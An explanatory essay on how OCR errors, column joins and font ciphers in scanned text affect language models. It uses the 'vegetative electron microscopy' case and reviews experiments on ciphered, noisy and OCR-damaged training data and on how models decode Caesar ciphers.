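A corrector can also replace an obvious error with a fluent one. Pleias' *Post-OCR-Correction*, a dataset of a billion words corrected by a language model, includes a newspaper passage in a mixture of French and English. The heading is "MONNAIE MARKET", and the date below it begins "Dimanche, May 26". OCR is unlikely to misread "Sunday" as "Dimanche", so the corrector probably translated part of an English article. The passage also compares trade figures for years that jump between the 1850s and the 1860s. At least one of the dates is probably wrong, but all are plausible, and a reader would need the original page to tell which.

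## "Vegetative electron microscopy", a scanning error that became a term

A fluent error from an old scan can also turn up in new writing. Since at least 2017, scientific papers have mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. Electron microscopes form images with a beam of electrons instead of light, and in the common scanning type the beam sweeps across the sample. Microbiologists use "vegetative" to describe bacterial cells that are growing, as opposed to dormant spores.

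*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) attributes "vegetative electron microscopy" to a bad scan and an unrelated mistranslation from Persian, and reports that language models from GPT-3 onward have learned it. Retraction Watch had described the scanning theory two months earlier, in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (February 2025).

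### Reading straight across two columns

The scanning theory comes from Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraud in scientific papers. After a Russian chemist told him about the phrase, which she or he had noticed in a 2022 paper, Magazinov pointed to a 1959 article in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Snoswell and colleagues describe the same fault in two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

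Readers who commented on Retraction Watch's article picked out the two sentences involved:

| Reading order | Text |
|---|---|
| Down the left column | what happens to the vegetative cell wall |
| Down the right column | by means of electron microscopy |
| Straight across | what happens to the vegetative electron microscopy |

Software that misses the gap between the columns makes this mistake on every line. Suppose each column has 50 lines of eight words. Reading across creates 50 false joins in the middle of the page, plus 49 more where the end of a right-hand line runs into the next line on the left. The other 700 pairs of neighbouring words, about seven in eight, are still correct.

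Most false joins produce obvious nonsense, but a few produce a plausible phrase. A commenter on Language Hat's blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* mentions "shake my booty", which someone had found in an 1863 English edition of *Don Quixote*. Another commenter attributes the phrase to the same kind of error.

The 1959 article appears in a Google search for "vegetative electron microscopy", which suggests that Google's copy of the text has the columns joined. This would explain how the words ended up next to each other in a digital text, but not why anyone writing about nanoparticles or wastewater would have copied them from an old article on bacteria.

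### One dot in Persian

Most of the papers that Magazinov's search turned up had authors from Iran. In Persian, "scanning" and "vegetative" are almost the same word:

| Persian | English |
|---|---|
| میکروسکوپ الکترونی روبشی | scanning electron microscope |
| میکروسکوپ الکترونی رویشی | vegetative electron microscope |

The Persian phrases differ only in the third letter of the last word, which has one dot below it in "scanning" and two in "vegetative". The two letters are next to each other on the standard Persian keyboard, so an author could have hit the wrong key, and a translator or translation program would then have correctly translated the wrong word. The Persian may instead have been right and the translator misread it. Snoswell and colleagues call it a translation error, while a follow-up by Retraction Watch raises the possibility of a typo.

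The way authors use the phrase supports this explanation. A commenter on Language Hat searched the papers on Google Scholar and found that in many of them the abbreviation SEM, for scanning electron microscope, appears right beside the phrase. One has "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)", followed by the model number of a Philips instrument. These authors evidently meant a scanning microscope. When the publisher MDPI corrected one of the papers, it replaced "vegetative" with "scanning".

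The dates also fit the Persian typo explanation. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Magazinov had suggested that an AI model picked it up from the 1959 article and put it into machine-written text, which other papers then plagiarized. This can't be how the 2017 paper got it, because OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. A translation program could have produced the phrase from the Persian typo without the old scan.

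Mistranslation is therefore the better explanation for the early papers, although nobody has published a Persian manuscript that contains the error. The scan may be a coincidence, since "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" are both common terms in biology, or it could have helped the mistake survive. One commenter on Language Hat imagines an overworked translator who doubts the phrase, searches for it, finds the badly scanned article and concludes that the term is real.

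### Which models completed the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the 1950s papers and checking whether the models continued with "vegetative electron microscopy" or with something sensible.

| Model | Released | Completed with the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Yes, consistently |
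| GPT-4o | 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Yes |

They give more detail for one version of GPT-3.5, whose 17 most likely completions were all "vegetative electron microscopy". These were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction, so the phrase was clearly favored, but the model could still produce alternatives.

Snoswell and colleagues then compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute explained in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that they could do this only because OpenAI had said it used Common Crawl for GPT-3.

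The comparison shows roughly when the phrase entered OpenAI's models, but it is weaker evidence of the phrase's source. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its training data also included two collections of books. A larger model can memorize rarer text, so GPT-3 might have learned the phrase from text that was also in GPT-2's training data but that GPT-2 did not retain. BERT is a poor comparison because it was trained to fill in missing words, not to continue a passage.

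Even if Common Crawl was the source, the phrase could have come from either the old scans or the Iranian papers. Freethink writes that the experiment seemingly proved Magazinov's theory right, but a model that had learned the term from Iranian abstracts might also use it to complete a passage about bacteria. Common Crawl consists mostly of ordinary web pages, which makes the abstracts a slightly more likely source. A Retraction Watch reader found the phrase in the web version of an Iranian abstract from 2020, and another noticed that it was missing from the PDF. That abstract came too late to influence GPT-3, whose Common Crawl data ended in 2019, but the abstracts from 2017 and 2019 could have reached the archive in the same way.

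A better test would use two kinds of prompt. The first would be a passage with the columns already joined, cut off just before "electron". A model that continued with the rest of the right-hand column, line by line, would almost certainly have memorized the scan. The second would be an ordinary sentence from a methods section, such as "We examined the surface of the nanoparticles by". A model that completed it with "vegetative electron microscopy" would have learned the phrase as the name of a technique. Snoswell and colleagues don't report a test of the second kind, so it is unclear how often a model would introduce the phrase when asked for help with a paper.

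Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on models released in 2026. The results would be harder to interpret now, because these models were probably trained on the 2025 news coverage, which repeatedly uses the phrase and explains that it is nonsense. A model could complete the old passage with the phrase and still answer correctly when asked whether the technique exists.

### Twenty-two papers and three publishers

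In April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, according to Snoswell and colleagues. They report that its use increased in the 2020s and suggest that language models contributed. This is plausible, but 22 papers are too few to establish a trend, and people could also have spread the phrase by copying each other. Nobody has shown that a model wrote the phrase in any particular paper.

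The publishers responded differently. In 2024, Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper in which the chemist had first noticed the phrase. Retraction Watch quotes a notice that covers a group of articles and lists compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases among the concerns, so the odd wording was at most one reason for the retraction. Nicholas Wise, a Cambridge researcher, had also matched the paper to a Persian advertisement offering authorship for sale. MDPI kept its paper and corrected the wording and some irrelevant citations.

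Elsevier at first defended the phrase's use in a February 2024 article on agricultural waste. The article's senior author was an editor at the journal that published it. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief considered the phrase a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But Magazinov pointed out that the article was describing cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. Commenters on Language Hat found that the sentence summarized a 2011 study, which had used scanning electron microscopy. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

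The Problematic Paper Screener, a program by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, checks 130 million articles a week for signs of fake papers and misused AI, and the phrase is now one of those signs. A match is a good reason to read a paper more closely, but it doesn't prove fraud or AI use, since an honest author with a bad translation could produce the same words.

### Why filters for garbled text miss it

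Garbled characters are fairly easy to find because they form strings that no one would write. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is harder to find because it is a grammatical phrase made of dictionary words, and many real techniques have names made of an adjective followed by "electron microscopy". Recognizing the error requires knowing what the words mean, and several reviewers and editors did not object to the phrase.

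A filter that measures how well a language model predicts the text would do little better. Suppose encoding "vegetative" takes 20 more bits than encoding "scanning". In a paragraph of 1,000 bytes, this raises the average by 0.02 bits per byte. The median paragraph in Harvard's scanned books scored 1.51, so the difference would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in style. The original page is somewhat easier to catch. If each of its 99 false joins takes 10 extra bits and the page has 4,800 bytes, the average rises by about 0.2. But the other false joins are absent when someone copies only the phrase into an otherwise normal paper.

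Prediction also becomes less useful for detecting the error as it spreads. A model that has learned the phrase gives it a higher probability, so a filter based on that model is less likely to flag it. In the GPT-3.5 example, such a filter would have rated the sensible alternatives as more suspicious than the error.

Blocking the phrase by name would work, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, it would also remove articles that explain the mistake. The filtered training text might then not include the correction. The block would also miss other phrases that nobody has noticed yet.

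### How many other phrases are there?

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and consider it highly likely that language models have others. If each badly read page has 99 false joins between columns, a thousand such pages contain almost 100,000. But most of these joins make no sense and occur only once, so a model is unlikely to learn them. "Vegetative electron microscopy" was unusual because it looked like the name of a real technique and a separate mistake in another language kept producing it. A join without these advantages would probably have stayed in the old scan.

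Other strange phrases in the literature have different causes. Some authors disguise copied text by replacing words with synonyms, which turns "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) reports that the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged 47,581 papers from the engineering publisher IEEE, 6,583 of them for such "tortured phrases", about 300 times the number of papers with "vegetative electron microscopy". No Breakthroughs' *Fishy Text in Research Articles* describes a case that its author investigated but could not explain, in which the scientific name of a small fish, *Parazacco spilurus*, appears in several papers whose titles have no obvious connection to fish.

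The method that exposed this phrase can't show how common such errors are, because investigators have to know what to look for. Corpus builders could instead take scanned pages with two columns, read them straight across, list the phrases that form where the columns meet, and search for those phrases in recent papers and model output. Most would presumably appear nowhere else. Any that did would need checking, since two ordinary words can also appear side by side in a sensible sentence.

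## Experiments that put ciphered or noisy text into training on purpose

Nobody could tell whether GPT-3 had learned "vegetative electron microscopy" from old scans or from Iranian abstracts, because its training text may have contained both. Researchers can avoid this problem by damaging text themselves, training one model with a known amount of it and another without it, and comparing the two. Several teams have done this with ciphers, random tokens and simulated OCR errors, mostly for reasons unrelated to bad PDFs.

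### Training on cipher first and English second

*Crypto-LLM* (Kobashi, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2025) proposes enciphering private documents before training on them, so that the model doesn't memorize the names they contain. The model then learns ordinary English from a smaller amount of plain text.

Their cipher changes letters but not digits, spaces or punctuation. A repeating key sets how far each letter shifts in the alphabet. A one-letter key shifts every letter by the same distance, much as in the PDFs whose fonts shift the alphabet by three places. With a ten-letter key, the same word can be enciphered in up to ten ways, depending on where in the key it starts.

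The experiment went as follows:

1. Split a sample of about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in a ratio of three to one.
2. Encipher the larger part and train a model with 551 million parameters on 7.8 billion tokens of it.
3. Continue training the same model on 2.6 billion tokens of plain English from the smaller part.
4. Repeat this with keys of 1, 10 and 100 letters, and train comparison models that had either plain English or nothing at all in the first stage.

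All the models then took seven standard tests. The last column leaves out one of them, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| First stage | Average of seven tests | ARC-Easy (school science) | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 42.8% | 53.1% | 39.7% |
| Key of 1 letter | 37.5% | 45.7% | 36.1% |
| Key of 10 letters | 37.5% | 41.5% | 35.0% |
| Key of 100 letters | 34.8% | 40.0% | 34.2% |
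| None | 34.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| (Guessing) | 35.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% |

On the seven-test average, the 1-letter and 10-letter keys gave the same benefit, about a third of that from plain English. The tie depends on BoolQ, where the two models scored 45.6% and 52.6%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without BoolQ, the benefit shrinks steadily as the key gets longer. ARC-Easy is the most informative test because every model did clearly better than guessing. On that test, the 1-letter key gave 55% of the benefit of plain English, and the 100-letter key gave about a fifth.

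The differences are small, and Kobashi and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. The longer keys may also have been at a disadvantage because they break words into more tokens. The paper gives a single token count for the first stage. If that count applies to every model, the model with the 100-letter key was trained on only a little over half as much text as the model with the one-letter key.

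### What carried over and what stayed hidden

A fixed shift, which uses a one-letter key, changes the spelling of every word but leaves the statistics of the language unchanged. Knowing the previous token leaves 7.37 bits of uncertainty about the next one in both the plain text and the shifted text, compared with 8.05 bits for the 100-letter key. A model can therefore learn from shifted text that some words come before nouns, or that a rare word tends to recur later in the same article. When it is then trained on English, it needs new vectors for the tokens but may keep much of what its inner layers do with them. Kobashi and colleagues say the mechanism is still unclear.

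The setup may have made the transfer easier than it would be in an ordinary corpus, because some of the most common ciphered tokens may have had the same number as their English counterparts. The cipher and English had separate tokenizers. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pairs first, and a fixed shift doesn't change how frequent each pair is, so the two vocabularies should begin in much the same order.

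Facts were much harder to learn from the ciphered documents than grammar was. In one test, the researchers removed a person's name from a sentence and checked which of 1,000 names the model rated most likely. The model trained on plain English throughout picked the right name in 68 of 1,000 attempts. The models with keys of 1, 10 and 100 letters got 16, 11 and 7 right, and the model that skipped the first stage got 4. The model with the 1-letter key, the simplest cipher, may have learned a few names from the ciphered text, or it may only have been better at English and so better at guessing which kind of name suits a sentence.

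In another test, the researchers gave each model 100,000 short prompts and searched the output for passages of at least 35 words from the training data. They recovered 35 different passages from the plain-English model and 6, 1 and 2 from the three models trained on cipher. Most of these were standard notices, such as warnings that a page is no substitute for medical advice. The same notices appear on many websites, so the models trained on cipher probably learned them from the plain English in their training data.

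Neither test required a model to decipher a sentence. The second stage may also have erased some of what the models had learned about the cipher, since it contained only ordinary English. In a real corpus, damaged and readable documents are mixed throughout.

By the end of the first stage, the models with 10-letter and 100-letter keys had a lower loss per token than the one trained on plain English. Kobashi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned the more complex patterns, but the losses aren't directly comparable because the tokens differ in length. A token covers about 4.4 characters of the plain text and only 2.4 of the text with the 100-letter key, so a loss of 3 nats per token would be 0.68 per character for the plain text and 1.24 for the ciphered text. The model with the 100-letter key could have had the lower loss per token and still predicted its text less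 well.

*CryptGPT* (2024), a post on Hugging Face, describes two models trained only on enciphered text. Its author used a repeating key to shift every character of OpenWebText, including the spaces, and trained models of GPT-2's design with 137 million and 812 million parameters on the result. The post says that they perform as well as the ordinary GPT-2 but supports this only with a loss curve and one sample. The author enciphered the word "hello", gave it to the larger model and deciphered the reply, which contains "Good luck to you!" and a fairly grammatical sentence about baby boomers. The model had evidently learned to write English in cipher, but it could not have learned to translate the cipher into plain English because its training data contained no plain text.

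### English beside a copy of itself

A model trained on both the original and ciphered versions of a text may learn to connect them. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* with a language they called Fake-English. They made it by adding a large constant to the code point of every character in English Wikipedia text, so it shared no characters with the original. They then trained BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, on both.

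BERT couldn't get the constant directly from its input, because token numbers are unrelated to code points. The model receives two unrelated sets of tokens and no dictionary that maps one to the other.

K and colleagues next trained the model, using only Fake-English examples, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 78.0% of new examples in Fake-English and 77.5% in real English, where guessing would give about 33%. On a second task, finding names in a text, the score fell only from 78.9 to 76.6. The model must have represented the two versions in nearly the same way.

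This can happen because the same inner layers process both versions. Suppose the corpus contains "The cat drank the milk", and the shifted word for "cat" is *cat\**. At first, the vectors for *cat* and *cat\** are random and unrelated. During training, the layers learn to use words like "cat" to predict words like "drank". If the vector for *cat\** moves close to the one for *cat*, those layers make better predictions in the shifted text too. Learning a second set of rules for *cat\** would take more parameters. Training can therefore pull matching words together even though the model is never given the pairings.

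The layers need a good deal of shared structure for this to work. K and colleagues trained other models on Fake-English and a real second language, then shuffled the words within each sentence. With full shuffling, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi. When they replaced the Spanish sentences with random words that matched only the frequencies of Spanish words, accuracy was 35.4%, barely above guessing. BERT needed information about which words occur together, not just the word frequencies that a human codebreaker looks at first.

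Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested which parts of the setup mattered, using models small enough to train in under 40 minutes. Their text was a simple English New Testament of 228,000 words, and they made the copy by adding 2,048 to the number of every token. To score a model, they took sentences or words in one version and checked whether the nearest neighbor of each in the other version was its counterpart. A score of 1 means the nearest neighbor was always the counterpart.

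| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Small model, same verses in both versions | 0.70 |
| Different half of the text in each version | 0.25 |
| Model 12 times as wide | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each version | 0.30 |
| Model 12 times as wide, with separate position vectors | 0.01 |
| Copy with its word order reversed | 0.01 |

Position vectors encode where each token stands in a sentence. BERT normally uses the same position vectors for the original text and its copy, which helps it match the two. Reversing the word order in the copy destroyed the match almost completely, even though each sentence kept the same words.

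The 0.25 is more relevant to damaged PDFs than the 0.70, because a corpus usually won't contain a clean copy of every garbled document, though some papers are available both as a web page and as a broken PDF. Some of the drop must come from having less text, since each version had only half as many verses and the model became worse at predicting words in general. K and colleagues had about a gigabyte of Wikipedia text, but the same articles may have appeared in both versions.

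### How the proportions matter

Damaged text is normally a small minority of a corpus, but these experiments used about equal amounts of both versions. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) varied the proportions, using copies of English that shared no vocabulary. Models trained on equal amounts showed no strong transfer from one copy to the other. When the amounts were unequal, the models performed better than those trained on a single language, and their internal representations of the copies were more alike. The paper interprets this as the model reusing the same circuits for both.

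A plausible reason is that a model with plenty of text in both versions can learn each one separately. If one version is rare, the model sees too little of it to learn its grammar from scratch and gains more by connecting it to what it has already learned. However, the link between similar representations and better performance was less evident in English and French.

The weak transfer with equal amounts is hard to reconcile with K and colleagues' result. Differences in what the two studies measured may explain some of the conflict. K and colleagues tested whether a skill learned in one version worked in the other, while the 2024 paper compared its models with ones trained on a single language.

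### How a font cipher differs from Fake-English

In Dufter and Schütze's copy, every shifted token corresponds to exactly one English token. A font cipher in a real corpus is much less regular, because developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary almost entirely from readable text. The tokenizer has a single token for "the" but probably splits "WKH" into two or three. If the spaces are also missing, a token can start in one word and end in the next. The model would have to match varying groups of tokens to whole words.

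There is some evidence that this is harder. K and colleagues found that cutting the text into single characters made transfer significantly worse. *BERT Cannot Align Characters* (2021) compared how well BERT matched English letters to those of Fake-English, German and Greek. Fake-English was the easiest and Greek by far the hardest, but the paper concludes that BERT doesn't match characters adequately.

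A font cipher also reuses symbols that already have a meaning, unlike Fake-English, where a shifted letter can never be mistaken for a normal one. A D in a garbled PDF may stand for an *a* or for itself, and the model has to infer which from the surrounding text. This is probably the easier part of the problem, since a few words like `WKH` and `DQG` are enough to identify the cipher.

*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a model designed for roughly the situation where every document is enciphered with its own key. Its predictions don't depend on which symbol stands for which letter, so it treats an enciphered "the quick brown fox" exactly like the original. The researchers recovered the cipher key by training a small additional network on the model's internal activations. Training on next-character prediction can therefore teach a model to infer a key from context, at least when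 its design prevents it from memorizing what the symbols mean.

Ordinary language models can memorize ciphered text, so there is less reason to expect them to learn to undo the cipher. *Rashid* (2026) gave existing models text in which every letter had been replaced using a table unknown to them, and they could not decipher it even with step-by-step instructions. The cipher appeared only in the prompts, so the models had never trained on text that used that table.

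### Random tokens

Damaged text that a model can't decode may still waste some of its training. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, measured this effect with random tokens, which contain nothing to decode. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens added. They made about 100 tokens more common than the rest in the noise, because real gibberish also tends to repeat certain characters. Each model processed about 197 billion tokens, so it saw the same text many times.

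The noise had very little effect on how well the models predicted clean text. Training data with 5% noise raised the loss by 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained equally long on clean text, so part of the increase came from spending training time on noise. The result was similar for a model with 774 million parameters, whose loss after 100,000 training steps was 2.83 nats with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

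One reason is that the noise is easy to recognize. After a few random tokens, a model can infer that more will follow and spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't have to change its predictions for normal sentences. Another reason is that the noise contains almost nothing to learn. If all 50,256 tokens are equally likely, no model can get its average loss on them below 10.8 nats, and once it reaches that level the noise has little further influence on its training.

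Ru and colleagues put the first point into mathematical form. Let *α* be the share of noise. If no passage could be both noise and real text, the total loss is just a weighted average:

total loss = *α* × loss on noise + (1 − *α*) × loss on clean text

Write *p*ₙ and *p*꜀ for the typical probability that a model trained on clean text gives to the correct token in noise and in clean text. Suppose that this model could raise *p*ₙ by a small amount, but only by lowering *p*꜀ by *k* times as much. Ru and colleagues prove that the exchange never pays if

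*α* ≤ *k p*ₙ / (*p*꜀ + *k p*ₙ)

A large *k* means that learning the noise greatly reduces accuracy on real text, so a model does best by not learning it. For example, with a loss of 2.9 nats on clean text and 12 on noise, a 5% share of noise would have no effect on the best model if *k* were above about 470. Ru and colleagues estimate *k* from their trained models and find it far above 1, but the theory doesn't determine its value in advance. The theory is therefore better at explaining why the effect can be small than at predicting its size.

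A model with low loss may still be less useful for other tasks. Ru and colleagues froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the model trained without noise and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% noise. They also trained a model with 5% noise, about two thirds of it drawn from a band of only 1,000 tokens. That model predicted clean text better than the one trained with 5% evenly spread noise, but its average accuracy was only 69.8%. The deficit disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so this is weak evidence that repetitive noise harms a model in ways the loss doesn't reveal.

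The noise in this experiment also came in long separate blocks, and a model can treat a whole block as noise. Mojibake usually appears inside otherwise good sentences, so a model can't treat the whole passage that way. After reading "The cafÃ© on the first", for example, it still has to predict "floor".

### Junk that reads like text

Readable junk can do far more harm than gibberish. Ru and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who found that low-quality data sometimes cut the amount of knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20. Unlike gibberish, which contains nothing worth storing, useless but well-formed statements look like facts, so the model may use capacity on them that it could have used for better ones.

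As a remedy, Allen-Zhu and Li put the source's name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each document. The model could then learn which sources were worth remembering without labels identifying the good ones.

This suggests that, in damaged corpora, a page of shifted letters may do less harm than a page of fluent text with its columns joined. It also suggests that labeling documents from old OCR, an easy precaution, might help a model keep their errors apart from better text, though Allen-Zhu and Li's result concerns sources in general, not scans.

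### Misread letters at a fixed rate

OCR errors occur inside sentences that are otherwise worth learning from. Unlike talkie's makers, Ignat, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, controlled the error rate, although they trained an existing translation model further instead of starting from nothing. The model had 615 million parameters and covered 124 languages. They tested Khmer, Pashto and Tamil in this way:

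1. Find the ten most frequent mistakes that a good OCR system makes in the language.
2. Insert these mistakes at random into 10,000 or 20,000 clean sentences, at character error rates of up to 20%.
3. Let the model translate the damaged sentences into English.
4. Train the model to translate that English back into the damaged sentences, and test it on clean ones.

The damage made very little difference on average up to an error rate of about 4%. If errors fall at random, that rate puts a mistake in nearly a fifth of five-letter words.

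Beyond that, the kind of error mattered a great deal. Ignat and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score of up to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. With 20,000 sentences, the changes were roughly as follows:

| Kind of error | 10% of characters | 20% of characters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra characters | Negligible | −2 points |
| Wrong characters | −2 points | −6 points |

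The most common missing or extra character was the space, which may be why those errors did so little harm. A wrong letter is more likely to produce a different word. Wrong letters also did more damage with 20,000 sentences than with 10,000, presumably because the model had more chances to learn them.

Training on damaged text was still better than leaving it out. In a separate test on Nepali, adding 30,000 sentences of uncorrected OCR from real books raised the score by about 7 points. For a language with few other sources, discarding every imperfect scan could therefore do more harm than keeping the errors.

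Many real scans exceed the 4% limit. On PDFs of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the better of two OCR systems had error rates of 12.8% for Khmer, 27.5% for Pashto and 11.2% for Tamil. Some of these rates may be too high, because the reference text didn't always match the page. For instance, both systems had the same 25.1% error rate on the Swedish PDF, but 0.1% on Swedish PDFs made from known text.

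Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, point out that real OCR errors are less evenly spread than randomly inserted ones. They turned 10 million sentences into images in 90 fonts, distorted the images, ran OCR on them and trained a language model on the output. Its representations made another model better at labelling names and parts of speech in text with OCR errors. Training on damaged text can therefore help when the model will be used on damaged text.

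### From these doses to a real corpus

At least 1% of the text in each of these pretraining experiments was damaged, and in several, half or more was ciphered or shifted. The long runs of ÃÂ took up only about 0.003% of OpenWebText, and font-ciphered English probably also makes up far less than 1% of most corpora. If 5% random noise raises the loss by only 0.2%, gibberish on this scale should have almost no effect on a model's general ability.

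Whether a model learns the cipher depends on the total amount of ciphered text as well as its share of the corpus. If 0.01% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens has the same font offset, that is a billion tokens, about an eighth of what Kobashi and colleagues used in their first stage and thousands of times as much text as Dufter and Schütze's New Testament. A model could well learn the cipher from a billion tokens that share one key. If the same billion tokens were spread over a million private keys, the model would see only about a thousand tokens for each.

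The effect of model size is harder to predict. Dufter and Schütze's wider model connected the two versions less well, presumably because it had room to learn them separately. But it was trained on very little text, and a larger model can also learn patterns that are too rare for a smaller one. The largest model trained on ciphered text in these experiments had 812 million parameters, and no experiment combined a large model with a very small share of font cipher. An experiment could test that combination by enciphering a few thousand documents that contain invented facts, mixing them into an ordinary corpus, and asking the trained model about those facts in plain English.

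## Whether models can read shifted text without working it out

Researchers can also test existing models for traces of shifted text by giving them a sentence in cipher and asking for the original.

A model can decode shifted text in two ways. If its training data contained enough text with the same shift, it may be able to write the plain text immediately. This single-pass decoding suggests that the model has learned a mapping from the shifted letters to English. A model can also reason in writing, moving each letter along the alphabet and then combining the results. This requires only knowledge of the alphabet, so it also works on shifts that were never in the training data. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show that the training data included text with that shift.

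A model's reply may not show whether it read shifted text directly or worked it out. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) gave several chatbots a message in rot-13 (a shift of 13 places) asking them to call the sender Christopher. OpenAI's "Instant" model replied "Yes, Christopher", but only after seven seconds of reasoning. DeepSeek's instant mode took 21 seconds, and its log shows it converting the message letter by letter.

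### Common shifts and rare ones

The best evidence that exposure matters comes from 2023, when the leading models didn't reason before answering unless someone asked them to. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 shifts of the alphabet. Each prompt stated the shift, gave one example and asked the model to decode a new sentence. The 100 test sentences came from a news site, and the cipher left spaces and punctuation in place.

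| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 0% | 82% |
| 2 places | 0% | 2% |
| 3 places | 0% | 76% |
| 13 places | 21% | At least 50% |
| Any other | 0% | Under 3% |

Shifting by two places is no harder than shifting by three, but it is much rarer on the web. People on forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, and lessons on ciphers usually demonstrate a shift of one place or Caesar's shift of three. McCoy and colleagues counted examples in C4, the cleaned web corpus, and found that shifts of one, three and 13 places were the three most common. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as the two-place shift.

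McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, and each model got more than 99% right. The models' difficulty with other shifts therefore wasn't due to not knowing how the words in their tokens are spelled.

Of the three common shifts, rot-13 was by far the most frequent in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three places. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. Damaged PDFs are not a good explanation for the pattern, because GPT-4 did best with a shift of one place, which neither of the known PDF offsets produces. They could in principle have supplied extra text with a three-place shift.

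Many of the wrong answers were fluent English. With a shift of 12 places, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, and one of them is correct, but the model made up the rest. With a shift of two places, "Well, if they don't come, so be it" became "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". This second answer counts as a failure, although the model had evidently recovered part of the sentence.

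McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule. For a ciphered text *c* and a possible answer *a*,

P(*a* | *c*) ∝ P(*c* | *a*) × P(*a*)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the cipher, and the second measures how likely the answer is in English. Only one answer fits, so the second factor wouldn't matter if the model estimated fit precisely. But suppose the model rates the correct sentence as only ten times as good a fit as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is a hundred times as likely in English, the model will give it ten times the probability of the correct one.

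GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 depended on how probable the answer was. It decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of improbable ones made by replacing and shuffling words. One sentence of intermediate probability began "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users". GPT-4 changed "Annathon" to "Annabeth" and "Copyright" to "Prophetic" but got everything else right. If a model decodes shifted PDFs in the same way, it will recover common phrases more reliably than names and unusual terms, which carry much of the information.

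### What written reasoning changes

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode shifted seven-letter words. For most shift sizes, it got no words right when it had to answer directly. When it wrote out the decoded letters one by one, its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters.

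Even when it wrote out its steps, GPT-4 did unusually well at rot-13. This is the hardest shift to calculate, because a model can treat a shift of 25 places as one place in the other direction but has no such shortcut for 13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had also memorized a direct mapping for rot-13 in training, which could give it the right answer when the written steps went wrong.

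The results for nonsense words such as "xcbrouw" support this, since a model can't guess them from its vocabulary. GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter for 84 of 100 such words in rot-13 and still gave the correct final answer for 19 of them. With a shift of four places, it made mistakes in 79 words and recovered only one. (The mistakes in rot-13 may also have been smaller and therefore easier to correct.)

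Prabhakar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could do the steps without writing them out. They told it to think of each decoded letter but write an asterisk in its place. Accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers, so the gain had come from writing out the letters.

OpenAI then trained models to reason at length before answering, which made rare shifts much easier for them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview handled shifts of 12 and 13 places about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with 13 places (rot-13) when the answer was less probable. The model also wrote far more reasoning tokens for the 12-place shift, even where its accuracy was nearly the same, so reasoning length can help identify an unfamiliar cipher even when accuracy is similar.

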